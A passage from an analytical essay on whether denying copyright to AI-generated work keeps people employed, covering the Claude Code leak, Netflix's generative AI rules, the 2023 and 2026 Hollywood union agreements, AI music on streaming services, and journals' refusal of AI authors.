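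**Contracts** can forbid customers to copy, take apart or share a program, whether or not anyone owns a copyright in it, but they bind only the people who agree to them. A stranger who found the leaked code on GitHub had no contract with Anthropic. Copyright normally restricts what such people can do with a program. Free software projects have the same problem on a larger scale. Many use "copyleft" licences, which let anyone change and redistribute a program on condition that they pass on the same freedoms, and the FSFE warns that nobody can impose such a condition on code without copyright. Losing copyright can therefore hurt volunteers who want to keep software open as well as companies that want to keep it closed.

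Many firms avoid handing over their code by running the software on their own servers and charging for access, an arrangement known as software as a service. Claude Code is partly protected in this way, because the program runs on the customer's computer but sends its requests to a model that runs elsewhere. Anyone who copied the leaked program still had to pay for access to that model or connect the program to a different one. Hosting doesn't suit programs that must run inside a car or a medical device. It also doesn't stop a competitor from studying what a service does and having an AI system build another. Tsang and colleagues report that the shares of some software-as-a-service companies fell sharply in early 2026, as investors worried that AI agents would take over the work customers used those services for.

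Releasing changes quickly protects a firm because a copy is soon out of date. A single engineer made 20 or more changes a day, so the leaked version of Claude Code would not have matched the current one for long. But the leak also disclosed features Anthropic had not released, so competitors, who have fast AI tools of their own, could start building them early. A company that relies on releasing improvements before its rivals will also be reluctant to have its engineers rewrite working code to add the human work that copyright may require.

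A familiar brand and the trouble of switching products keep customers even when a substitute is free. Anyone could use Claw-Code, but a company that had built its daily work around Claude Code would have had to trust an unknown developer for updates and security if it switched. In an assessment for investors after the leak, PitchBook (2026) rated Anthropic's competitive position highly because Claude Code was embedded in its customers' work. A start-up without customers has no such advantage, and an established company could copy its product and sell it under a better-known name.

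Patents are another option, and Tsang and colleagues expect them to become more important because an engineer can conceive a new method even if AI writes the code for it. But patents are slow and expensive to obtain, and many software ideas do not qualify.

Together these substitutes seem to have been enough for Anthropic. In February, before the leak, Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion. The news site Martin Cid reports that the company expected total revenue of $10.9 billion for April to June, up from $4.8 billion in the previous three months, with much of the growth coming from its programming tools. Fast-rising demand could have hidden some losses from the leak, and the figures don't show how a smaller company would have fared. But they make it hard to argue that a firm needs secure copyright in its code to prosper.

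### Have firms kept programmers to secure copyright?

Some evidence suggests that firms have changed how they work. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*, from July 2026, reports that businesses are documenting what their engineers contribute, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets. Clients of the law firm Sterne Kessler are writing internal rules on AI use so that they can still claim protection. Evren adds that investors and acquirers now ask who owns AI-written code before they close a deal, so the records can affect a firm's price even if it never goes to court.

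Supporters of the human authorship requirement would hope that firms keep people on high-value projects. But firms have other reasons to do so, such as security and avoiding expensive mistakes, and nobody seems to have counted the programmers who owe their jobs to copyright. Most of the advice is about record-keeping, as it is for pictures. Evren recommends that programmers write down which designs they rejected and what they restructured. This takes minutes, and programmers who already make such decisions only have to describe them better.

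Some firms may have stopped talking about using AI to write software. Lee told Jahner that boasts about fully AI-written software had become less common since the leak. In *Have businesses, AI engineers finally stopped boasting about their 100% vibe coded computer programs?*, Lee quotes Ryan Abbott, Stephen Thaler's lawyer, who remembers drug companies advertising that their AI generated new drugs until Thaler lost his patent case, when "all that stuff fell off the internet". This is Abbott's recollection, not a study. If he is right, the refusals changed what firms said in public but not necessarily who did the work, and they may have made it harder for outsiders to find out who did it.

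### The four conditions

The Copyright Office takes the position that code people obtained only by prompting is not protected, though no court has confirmed this for software. British law may protect such code, since section 9(3) covers literary works, which include programs.

Most of the industry's largest firms can manage without secure copyright, at least in code they run on their own servers. Copyright matters more to companies that sell programs for customers to install, start-ups that hope to be bought, and free software projects that depend on copyleft. They have reason to pay for some human work, provided the resulting copyright would stop the copying they fear. A thin copyright would have helped Anthropic against the 97 repositories, but probably not against Claw-Code.

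The cheapest way to qualify for copyright is probably to have an engineer choose the program's structure and record the choice. Under Lee's approach this would be enough for a thin copyright, and one experienced engineer could do it for a very large program. Lee's fallback, a new right for vibe-coded software, might remove even the incentive to employ that engineer if Congress granted it regardless of who designed the program.

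An engineer who decides how a large system fits together has a meaningful economic role because her judgement changes the product and few people could replace her. She would have that role even without copyright, because the program might not work if she chose badly. Her employer gets the copyright, and some employers claim more than the work she does for them. Evren describes a developer in San Francisco who used Claude Code both at work and for a fitness app he built in his free time. His company claimed the app because the AI tool had access to the company's files. Evren thinks the argument is legally wrong, but the developer would have to contest it with the company that pays his salary.

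## Film and television: studios that need copyright and writers with a contract

A studio has to show its film to the public, and viewers may be able to copy it, whereas a software company can keep its program on its own servers. A studio also spends most of a film's budget before the film earns anything, so it has almost as much reason as a drug company to do whatever the law requires for exclusive rights. Unlike most programmers, Hollywood's writers and actors have unions that bargain over AI.

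### Exclusive licences as a reason to hire people

Noti-Victor and Tang count more than 90 copyright lawsuits against AI companies, but put more weight on the fact that film, music and publishing companies earn their money by licensing exclusive rights. A Spanish broadcaster, for example, will pay well for a drama series if no other Spanish channel may show it. If a machine made the series and nobody owns it, every channel can show it for free. According to Noti-Victor and Tang, companies that depend on exclusive licences therefore have a reason to keep human creators.

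Brookings' *Copyright alone cannot protect the future of creative work* (2025) accepts much of this reasoning, although it favours copyright for people who create works by prompting. It predicts that if companies cannot stop others from copying AI output, they may have to keep employing many experienced creative workers at good salaries. But it considers this effect unintended and unrelated to copyright's purpose, and doubts that the rule will last. Established publishers and music companies may like the rule now, because it discourages upstarts from flooding the market with AI-made books and songs. Later they will want to use the technology themselves and will need copyright in the results. These firms, whose need for copyright is supposed to protect workers, would then have the strongest reason to lobby against the rule.

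Most films that use AI will also contain plenty of human work, which weakens the incentive to hire people for the sake of copyright. AI-made effects have no copyright, but a rival who wanted to reuse a generated explosion would have to cut it out of footage that the studio does own. A generated monster is easier to take, because the rival can put it in a new film without copying any footage. Studios should therefore have a fairly strong reason to pay writers and character designers, and a weak one to pay the people who fill in crowds and clean up backgrounds.

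### What Netflix tells its producers

Netflix's rules for the companies that make its programmes roughly fit this pattern. Netflix expects producers to report any planned use of generative AI, according to its guidance, *Using Generative AI in Content Production*. A conversation may be enough if the output copies nobody else's work, the tools don't learn from production data, the material is temporary, and AI does not replace performances or union work without consent. Anything that will appear in the finished programme needs written approval.

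TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes a stricter rule for main characters, key visual elements and fictional settings that are central to the story. Netflix's example is a second killer doll to join Young-hee, the giant doll in *Squid Game*. A studio can sell toys and costumes based on a character like that for years, so it would lose a lot if anyone could copy the character.

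The guidance is less clear about Netflix's reasons. It warns that generated content in the final cut can raise "legal, copyright, or trust issues with the audience". Netflix may fear owning too little of the finished work, or being sued by someone whose work the model copied. Its advice to check whether generated posters and signs need rights clearance suggests a fear of lawsuits. Its rule that the final version of a prominent prop, such as a document that a character reads aloud, should involve "meaningful human input" suggests a concern about ownership, because the Copyright Office requires something similar. Much of the rest of the guidance concerns privacy, actors' consent and misleading the audience, so copyright is at most one of several reasons for keeping people involved.

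The rules have not stopped Netflix from using AI widely. TVBEurope's *Netflix reveals GenAI used on 300 titles this year* reports that the company had used generative AI in roughly 300 titles by July 2026, most heavily in post-production. One of those titles, the documentary series *The American Experiment*, has 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage. According to Fortune's *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (2026), Netflix made that footage in half the usual time and at half the cost. In March, Netflix bought the actor Ben Affleck's film technology company, InterPositive, reportedly for up to $600 million. Netflix is projected to spend about $20 billion on content, so a 5% saving would be $1 billion.

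### The writers' agreement of 2023, clause by clause

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American screenwriters, went on strike in 2023. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Double Bind*, a chapter of the *Harvard Law Review* survey, AI began as a minor issue in the negotiations and became a major one when the studios would not rule out replacing teams of writers with machine-written scripts. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that the union demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that it not be used as source material, and that nobody train AI on scripts covered by the agreement.

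The WGA (2023) memorandum that settled the dispute ran from 25 September 2023 to 1 May 2026. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the memorandum's Article 72, which deals with AI in seven paragraphs.

Paragraphs A and B define generative AI and deny it the status of a writer. Because AI is not a person, its text is not "literary material", the contract's term for the stories and scripts it covers. This resembles the refusal to list Thaler's machine as an author, and alone it would have had a similarly small effect on anyone's pay.

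Paragraph C is the one that affects pay. Studios pay less for rewriting an existing script than for writing a new one, so a studio might generate a draft with AI and hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate. Under paragraph C, the studio must tell the writer that the draft came from AI and ignore it when setting her pay and credit. The studio also cannot use the draft to deny her "separated rights", such as payments for sequels, which the writer of an original script can have even when the studio owns the copyright.

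Article 72 includes two worked examples. In the first, a company gives a writer a complete AI screenplay to rewrite. It must pay her at least the minimum for a screenplay, plus an extra amount that applies when a writer starts without assigned material. If a second writer later revises her version, he gets the rewrite rate, and her script counts when the parties decide on credits. In the second example, the AI supplies only a story, and the company must pay the writer for both the story and the television script. This also increases residuals, the further payments that writers receive when a programme is reused. For an hour-long, high-budget streaming episode, the 2026 agreement calculates them from a base of $30,398 for story and script, 44% more than the $21,058 for the script alone.

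Paragraph C applies only to AI text that nobody has published or otherwise exploited. A studio might try to evade it by putting an AI-generated novel online and then hiring a writer to adapt it, but the companies promised not to publish AI text for that purpose.

A writer may also use AI herself if the company agrees, and she gets full pay because the result counts as literary material. But the Copyright Office might refuse to protect some of that material. Paragraph D addresses this conflict by letting the company reject any use of AI that could harm the "copyrightability or exploitation of the work". This supports Noti-Victor and Tang's argument better than Netflix's guidance does, because it shows that the studios were worried about losing copyright and wanted the power to prevent it.

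Paragraph E bars companies from requiring writers to use a program such as ChatGPT to write scripts, though companies may require writers to use a plagiarism checker. The Guild did not win the ban it sought on AI training, and paragraph F only reserves each side's legal position. Under paragraph G, the companies must meet with the Guild at least twice a year, if the Guild asks, to discuss their use of AI.

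The main effect of Article 72, as the WGA's member guide *Artificial Intelligence* explains, is that a company cannot hand a writer an AI screenplay and pay her a rewrite fee. In its 2023 summary, the Guild went further and claimed that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material". But the article doesn't expressly forbid a studio to film an AI script without hiring a writer. The lack of copyright in such a script helps to deter this, because rivals could reuse its plot and dialogue.

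### What changed in 2026

Writers and actors agreed new four-year contracts in 2026. The writers' memorandum, WGA (2026), keeps the 2023 protections and makes one change on AI. A company that is paid to license scripts for training a commercial, public AI system must now notify the Guild. The Guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including writers' "remuneration, if any". The words "if any" allow the company to offer nothing. The Guild had other priorities because its health fund was short of money, and the Guild obtained a projected $280 million in new contributions from the companies.

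The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, got more. Its members were worried about "synthetics", AI-generated figures that look like real people but not like anyone in particular. The best known is Tilly Norwood. The union had planned to propose a "Tilly Tax", under which producers who cast a synthetic would pay an actor's wage into a fund. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, the studios would not consider it because they regarded synthetic actors as still hypothetical.

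The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the compromise. Producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They must notify the union and bargain. If a producer breaks these terms, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages, which may exceed what an actor would have earned.

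A synthetic must also offer "significant additional value" over a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of a real actor. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that the two can do much the same things, which would leave few roles where a synthetic qualifies. He expects each dispute to take about a month and hopes the delay and risk will deter producers. But the two sides did not define the phrase, so an arbitrator may have to decide, for instance, whether a smaller budget counts.

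Actors also gained more control over replicas of themselves. From July 2027, producers will need an actor's consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica. A producer who uses a replica the actor already had must pay the actor at least the daily minimum, and sometimes residuals. Producers also may not use a replica during a strike if they would normally need consent and the actor could refuse to work. The strike clause matters for the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which depends on people being able to withhold something that institutions need. A strike would achieve little if the studio could keep filming with copies of the strikers. The clause covers replicas of real actors and does not mention synthetics.

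TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* puts the vote against the deal at 8.58%, on a turnout of 19.25%.

### Copyright without a union, and a union without copyright

On Noti-Victor and Tang's argument, a studio might want a human writer but would not necessarily pay her well. Studios usually own the copyright in a script because the writer is an employee or signs it over, so a rule that makes her contribution valuable benefits the studio first. Thousands of writers could compete to rewrite an AI draft, but the union's minimum rates stop the writers they cover from underbidding each other.

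| Studio's decision | Effect of copyright | Effect of the 2026 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Film an AI script without a writer | Rivals may reuse the plot and dialogue | No express ban in Article 72 |
| Hire a writer to rework an AI draft | The studio can own what she adds | She gets pay and credit as first writer |
| Generate effects in post-production | The film as a whole keeps its copyright | Little, as neither union represents effects artists |
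| Cast a synthetic actor | Probably no rights in the generated performance | Notice, bargaining and possible damages |
| Use AI after Congress grants its output copyright | No reason left to hire people | Protections continue until 2030 |

The actors' agreement shows what bargaining can achieve without help from copyright. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) tells members that the employer legally owns everything it creates from their work on a film, including digital replicas. But the contract requires actors' consent for the replicas and, in most cases, further payment. The writers' agreement directly creates some jobs, which studios must fill even if they have no worries about copyright. On many pay-television and big-budget streaming series, the company must employ at least two writers from the writers' room during production, as well as the showrunner who leads the series. In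 2026, the WGA won an extension of this rule to more series, starting with writers' rooms that open in 2027.

Copyright may still have strengthened the writers' position. *Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Double Bind* argues that they used their standing as legal authors as leverage. During a strike, a studio can generate as many scripts as it likes, but it may not be able to own them. The double bind is that writers want to use AI in their own work but fear that it will replace them. A private agreement let them pursue both the use of AI and protection against replacement, whereas a court could only have decided who owned what. The chapter also warns that writers who sign away their rights may be left with nothing to offer but their "humanness", and could become redundant if the law stopped requiring a human author.

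The same chapter suggests that a clearer law could make writers' working lives worse. If the law clearly denied copyright to a scene that a writer generated with AI and lightly reworded, studios would have a reason to monitor how she writes.

Brookings argues that the lasting conflict over generative AI is between content owners and their own workers, and that copyright law cannot settle it. For example, if a studio licenses its scripts to an AI company for training, the studio collects the fee, and the Guild gets a notice and perhaps a meeting. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter predicts a similar result if the *New York Times* wins its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper would collect the money, and its journalists would get a share only if they renegotiated their contracts. *ARTificial*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, also considers copyright a poor tool for this purpose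 and warns that stretching it to deal with generative AI could fail to protect creators.

Brookings recommends the writers' agreement as a model, but few workers could negotiate one like it. Only 9.9% of American workers belong to a union, and the share is even lower in the creative industries where AI-generated content is likely to have the largest effect. Greeting card illustrators, for instance, would have the copyright rule but probably no union to negotiate a contract for them.

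### Have studios kept more people?

We cannot tell from the available figures whether refusing AI legal authorship protects jobs in film and television. In its summary of the 2026 agreement, the WGA says writers have fewer jobs because the industry has contracted, but it gives no figure and does not blame AI. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter cites a survey, commissioned by animation groups, which predicted that AI would disrupt more than 200,000 entertainment jobs by 2026. The survey did not count actual losses, and a "disrupted" job may have changed without disappearing.

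Job numbers alone can't establish whether the copyright rule worked. Writing jobs have fallen, but they might have fallen further without the rule. A studio may also keep a writer for reasons other than copyright, such as better scripts, a union agreement that requires her, or a director who insists. Guillermo del Toro, for example, who adapted *Frankenstein* for Netflix, has said he would "rather die" than use generative AI.

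Programmes made outside the United States could help to separate the effect of copyright from that of union contracts, because Netflix wants exclusive rights in those programmes too. StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production* points out that the company operates in 190 countries, many of them outside Hollywood's union agreements. One of the first series that its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, openly praised for using generative AI was *The Eternaut*, from Argentina. If Netflix used AI much more freely abroad than at home, that would suggest that the unions restrain it more than copyright does. One series cannot establish that it does, and Netflix has not published its AI use by country. The question affects a lot of work, since Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) attributes more than a third of all viewing to programmes in languages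 other than English.

### The four conditions

American law denies copyright to the AI-generated parts of a film but protects the human work around them. A studio can therefore automate much of post-production and still stop people from copying the film.

Film studios need copyright perhaps as much as drug companies need patents, and more than the other businesses in the cases so far need either. To protect it, the studios reserved the right in their contract with writers to refuse AI where it might endanger copyright.

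How much human work a studio must pay for depends on what it wants to own. Elisa Shupe edited almost every line of her ChatGPT novel but secured copyright only in the arrangement of the text, so a studio that wants firm rights in its dialogue and characters would be wise to have people invent them. For a feature film, this probably means weeks of skilled work, far more than the cheese picture needed. That is still a small part of the labour in making a film, and a writer who drafts with AI may be able to do the work of several writers.

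Unionized writers and actors get a share because their contracts give them one. A screenwriter who reworks an AI draft under the Guild's agreement has a meaningful economic role, since her judgement changes the script and she can strike with her colleagues. An effects artist whose shots Netflix can now generate at half the cost gets little help from copyright, and neither the writers' nor the actors' agreement covers her.

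## AI-made songs: income without copyright and hidden machine authorship

A song can earn streaming income even if nobody has the legal power to stop copies. Most songs are on every large service at once and earn money according to how often people play them. Musicians therefore rarely earn a premium for exclusivity, whereas a studio can charge a broadcaster more for a series that no rival channel may show. The fact that songs can earn money without this legal power weakens the case for relying on copyright to keep musicians in work.

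### How streaming services pay

Spotify pays out roughly two-thirds of its music revenue in royalties. About four-fifths of this goes to recordings and one-fifth to compositions, meaning the melody and lyrics. Spotify divides the money by each rightsholder's share of all plays, rather than paying a fixed price per play. If recording royalties in one country come to $1 million in a month and one person's tracks get 1% of the plays there, Spotify pays $10,000 to whoever delivered those tracks.

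Spotify usually pays a record label or a distributor. ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* explains that a musician without a label can pay a small fee to an upload service, such as DistroKid or TuneCore, and keep most of the royalties. To calculate the payment, Spotify has to know who delivered the track and how often people played it, but not whether that person could sue someone for copying it.

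Copying also threatens AI tracks less than it threatens most human ones. Anyone who wants a relaxing piano piece to upload can generate a new one about as easily as copy an existing one. A person who has uploaded ten thousand such pieces would lose little if somebody copied a few of them.

Royalties for compositions are harder to collect. The MLC, which collects some of them in the United States, follows the Copyright Office and does not register songs that AI generated entirely. According to BMI (2025), ASCAP and BMI in the United States and SOCAN in Canada, which license songs for performance and broadcast, also refuse such songs but accept those that people wrote partly with AI. Out of every $100 of Spotify's music revenue, about $53 goes to recordings and $13 to compositions. Uploaders who admit that their songs are wholly generated can earn a share of the $53 but not of the American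 part of the $13, while those who hide it may get both because the MLC does not itself assess who wrote a song.

### Ninety thousand tracks a day

The French service Deezer has been detecting AI music since early 2025 and publishes the most detailed figures. Writing for the company, Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks attract only 1% to 3% of plays, and up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025.

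Fraudsters typically upload tracks and have bots play them. Royalties come from a shared pool, so every fake play that earns money takes it from other musicians. AI helps fraudsters by generating thousands of tracks, which lets them avoid attention by giving each track only a few plays. Deezer withholds royalties for the fake plays it detects. Since April 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous twelve months, partly to stop fraudsters from spreading plays across many tracks.

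By Deezer's figures, AI tracks currently cost human musicians very little. If 85% of plays of AI tracks are fake and Deezer catches them all, the genuine plays make up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all listening. A musician who earns $10,000 a year from the service would lose roughly $15 to $45. The true loss may be larger, because 85% is the top of Deezer's range and some fraud presumably escapes detection. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which partly explains their small audience.

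Wendel also cites a much more alarming study by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. It estimates that nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or as much as €4 billion, will be at risk by 2028. This is a projection, and CISAC represents the people who would lose the money. But the low share of plays doesn't refute it, because streaming figures would not show a composer losing a commission for an advertisement, for example.

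### Xania Monet's record deal

Xania Monet is a fictional R&B singer. Telisha Jones, a designer from Mississippi, writes the lyrics and uses the AI music generator Suno to turn them into songs. In September 2025, Jones signed a deal with Hallwood Media, an independent music company, reportedly worth up to $3 million. The Decoder's *AI artist Xania Monet signs $3 million record deal with Hallwood Media* reports that one of Monet's songs had reached number 21 on Billboard's gospel chart and another had topped its R&B digital sales chart.

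Jones's strongest claim is to the lyrics. Her manager says about 90% of them draw on her own experiences. The lyrics also give her some control over the rest of the song, because anyone who uploads the whole track copies her words too. She could probably have such an upload removed.

Her claim to the melody is much weaker. Ranade (2025), in *Xania Monet Monet Monet*, asks what rights remain when a person supplies lyrics and prompts and an AI system generates the melody, harmony and vocals. If Suno composed the melody from Jones's prompts, the Copyright Office's reasoning about pictures suggests she does not own it. Another songwriter could then put new words to it without her permission.

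The recording probably has little protection either, because no person sang on it. Jones's manager told Billboard that the music combined Suno's output with live elements, and Jones could claim those elements. By contrast, the Copyright Office registered an AI-assisted recording by Randy Travis, a country singer who lost most of his singing voice after a stroke, according to the Library of Congress (2025). Another singer had performed the song, and AI made the voice sound like Travis's, so there was a human performance to protect.

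According to Billboard's sources, Jones herself is confident that she owns both the recordings and the compositions, and she told labels that she owned the recordings as a Suno subscriber. Suno tells paying subscribers that they own their songs, but Hypebot's *Why AI Song Generators Don't Grant Copyright* (2026) quotes terms in which Suno makes no promise that any copyright exists. Suno can agree not to claim the songs, but it cannot give Jones rights against other people if the law doesn't recognise those rights.

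Hallwood did not answer Billboard's questions about the deal. It may have wanted the lyrics, Jones's future songs and the royalties from tracks it delivers, none of which requires copyright in the recordings. Nathaniel Bach, a lawyer who writes about AI, thought labels were paying for publicity. Some major labels backed away, partly because they were suing Suno for training on their music. Doubts about copyright may have lowered the price, but they did not prevent the deal.

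Jones has a meaningful economic role, because the songs depend on her words and a company was willing to pay a lot for them. A conventional R&B record would also have needed a singer, and probably a producer and some musicians.

### Two reasons to hide AI

Jones was open about using Suno. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* (Noti-Victor, 2025) explains why many producers will not be. Noti-Victor and Tang later argued that copyright gives companies a reason to keep human creators. The earlier article examines a drawback of that arrangement, which Noti-Victor calls "hidden AI authorship", meaning the undisclosed use of AI for creative work that people normally attribute to a human.

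Copyright law gives labels one reason to hide machine authorship. A label that admits a machine composed a chorus loses exclusive rights in it, but appears to keep them if it credits a staff songwriter instead. The Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated parts, but the public can easily search its registrations, so an honest applicant also tells competitors which parts they may copy. Labels would no longer have this reason to hide machine authorship if the law protected machine output.

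There would still be another reason to hide machine authorship, because many people value a work less when they think a machine made it. In 2023 the director of Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* mentioned that AI had generated the images in its opening credits. After a public outcry, Marvel described AI as just one of its artists' tools and said no artists had lost their jobs. Noti-Victor also cites experiments in which people preferred art labelled as human-made. He suggests that some of these people worry about artists' jobs, while others want authenticity or feel attached to a particular performer.

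Music listeners report similar views. In an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, 80% wanted labels on AI music and 69% thought fully generated music threatened artists' livelihoods (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). But listeners can seldom act on these views by ear. In Deezer's survey a year earlier, 97% could not tell which of three songs were AI-generated. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one fully generated track in the playlists they brought with them. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

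Pop stars have long used ghostwriters, and the law does not make them disclose it. Noti-Victor thinks AI is different because consumers regard hiding its use as deceptive, and because art lets people encounter another person's mind. The argument about encountering a mind is more convincing for a singer's album about her divorce than for piano music that people put on while they study.

A label can hide its use of AI, collect the premium that listeners pay for human work, and claim copyright as well. It would then have no reason to hire musicians.

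### Four remedies

Noti-Victor considers several ways to give producers stronger incentives to be honest about their use of AI. The mildest is voluntary labelling, in which producers certify how they made each work. If listeners will pay more for human music, its makers have a reason to certify it, and listeners can become suspicious of songs without a certificate. Labelling helps only if somebody catches false certificates.

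Provenance records are machine-readable data that an AI tool attaches to its output when generating it. A music label hiding the machine's role would have to remove this data, which is harder to excuse than saying nothing. The EU's AI Act requires generative AI systems to mark their output, and California requires large AI companies to give the public detection tools, according to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork* (2026). A US federal bill introduced in 2023 has made little progress.

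Consumer protection law could punish deception without requiring every song to carry a label. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a seller misleads people about something that matters to them. A record company that invented a life story for an AI-generated singer would be an obvious target. The risk of a penalty might deter well-known companies, but the FTC has so far concentrated its AI enforcement on other issues, and it could not realistically investigate 90,000 tracks a day.

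The copyright misuse doctrine lets a court refuse to enforce a copyright whose owner has abused it, for example by claiming material that belongs to the public. Suppose a songwriter writes the verses, a machine writes the chorus, and the label claims copyright in both. If the label sues someone for copying and the defendant proves that a machine wrote the chorus, the label could lose the power to enforce its rights even in the verses. That risk gives the label a strong reason to disclose the machine's role.

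Denying copyright to AI-made work is most effective against companies that depend on enforcing copyright, such as film studios. Someone who lives on streaming royalties from AI-generated tracks may never sue anyone, and would keep collecting them even if no court would enforce the copyright.

Cooper (2025), in *The AI Authorship Distraction*, doubts that disclosing AI use is useful. He argues that people use AI for everything from trivial corrections to whole songs, so the public learns "precisely nothing" from a notice that someone used it, and that most claims can't be checked anyway. The first objection holds for a single vague label, but labels can be more specific. Spotify supports a standard for music credits that separates AI vocals, instruments, composition and post-production. Listeners seem to care about such differences. In the 2026 survey, 45% accepted a favourite artist using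 AI to produce, mix or master a track, while 54% objected to a full track with little human involvement. The second objection is stronger, especially for songs that mix human and machine work.

### What the streaming services have done

Streaming services have acted before legislators. Deezer began labelling AI tracks in June 2025, and its users should be able to hide them from search results by the end of 2026. Spotify has introduced an "AI Persona" badge for generated artists and no longer recommends 50 million AI tracks, according to Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*. TIDAL, a smaller service, has gone furthest. In June 2026 it announced that fully generated tracks would no longer earn royalties, according to Constantin (2026), in *TIDAL will cut off royalties for AI-generated music*. Five months later, when AI tracks made up more than 43% of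 its uploads, it announced a complete ban, according to Houghton (2026), in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*.

| Service | Recommends AI tracks? | Pays royalties on them? | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | No | Yes, for genuine plays | AI tracks with fake plays, or with no listener for six months |
| Spotify | Not from badged artists | Apparently, under its ordinary rules | "Spammy tracks", over 75 million so far |
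| TIDAL | Ban starts 9 December | No | All wholly generated tracks, about 27 to 29 million |

PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* is the source for Deezer's deletion rules, and Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) is the source for Spotify's. Bonifacic's *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely* (2026) gives the higher number for TIDAL, and Resnikoff's *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026) gives the lower one.

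These rules protect streaming income more directly than copyright does. The uploader of a generated recording can still collect royalties if it is refused copyright, but TIDAL's policy stops those payments. A service can also apply its policy to millions of tracks without a lawsuit. But on Deezer's current figures, ending all payments for AI tracks would give the musician who earns $10,000 a year less than $50 extra. Keeping AI tracks out of recommendations may be worth more to her because it could stop their share of listening from growing, though nobody can tell how large that share would otherwise become.

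The rules also increase the reward for hiding AI use, since a generated song that passes as human avoids the badge and keeps its place in recommendations. Unlike the Copyright Office, the services don't have to rely on what applicants tell them, because software can examine the sound itself. Deezer says it filters 99.9% of AI-made music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026), but this is the company's own figure, and it sells its detector to others. A producer could still evade detection by having a machine compose a song and hiring people to perform it. This would deceive listeners about who wrote the song, but it would give a singer and a band some work.

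Jones's lyrics give her a good copyright claim to part of each Xania Monet song, but a service that analyzes the audio might still classify the recording as fully generated. A strict ban on such recordings could therefore take income from a human lyricist but not from a producer who sings machine-written lyrics himself.

A streaming service can drop its rules at any time. It has a reason to keep them while subscribers dislike AI music and fraud is expensive. But 61% of streaming users told Ipsos they would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity. If they enjoy what they hear, services may prefer AI music because it costs them less than human-made music.

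### The four conditions

American law probably denies copyright to both the composition and the recording of a song that AI generated entirely. The collecting societies apply this rule to compositions, but Spotify and Deezer pay for recordings without applying it.

People who upload background music in bulk don't need copyright. Record companies need it more, because they license well-known songs to films and advertisers and want to remove unauthorised copies. Their American trade association, the RIAA, applauded the Copyright Office's 2025 report, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Can AI-generated content be copyrighted?*. That fits Brookings' prediction that established companies will support the rule, which will mainly hinder newcomers.

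Writing the lyrics is probably enough to register a song with the collecting societies, and may take a practised writer only an hour or two. To secure rights in the recording as well, somebody has to sing, play or creatively edit it. A company therefore still has a reason to pay musicians if it wants firm rights in every part of a hit, but not if it only wants streaming royalties.

A lyricist as successful as Jones can bargain for a good share of the money, but the singers and instrumentalists whom Suno replaced get nothing from her copyright. The services' rules don't direct money to these performers either. Any royalties that AI tracks lose go to the remaining rightsholders in proportion to their plays, so most of the benefit goes to musicians who are already popular and to their labels.

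## Research papers: human names on machine results

Nearly all large scientific journals and archives refuse to list an AI system as an author, but this is their own policy rather than law. An editor can reject or retract a paper that breaks the rule, and an archive can ban the person who submitted it, but nobody loses a copyright or a patent. Researchers comply, at least on the title page, because jobs and grants depend on publications.

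Streaming services pay for a recording regardless of who made it, but universities care who wrote a paper. By late 2026, AI was also supplying many of the ideas in mathematics and theoretical computer science, while everyone still accepted that authors must be human. These fields show what happens to people's work under those conditions.

### Why journals and arXiv refuse AI authors

Several papers listed ChatGPT as an author soon after its release in November 2022, and publishers quickly ruled this out. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, says an author must take responsibility for the work, which software cannot do. It also says AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements.

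arXiv is a free archive where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Since 2023 it has told authors that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all its contents, however they produced them. Authors may use AI as a tool, as arXiv repeated in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). If the tool invents a reference, the people who signed are to blame. Pavel Etingof, a mathematician at MIT, gives students much the same advice: anyone who uses AI output in a paper has to check it (Etingof, 2026).

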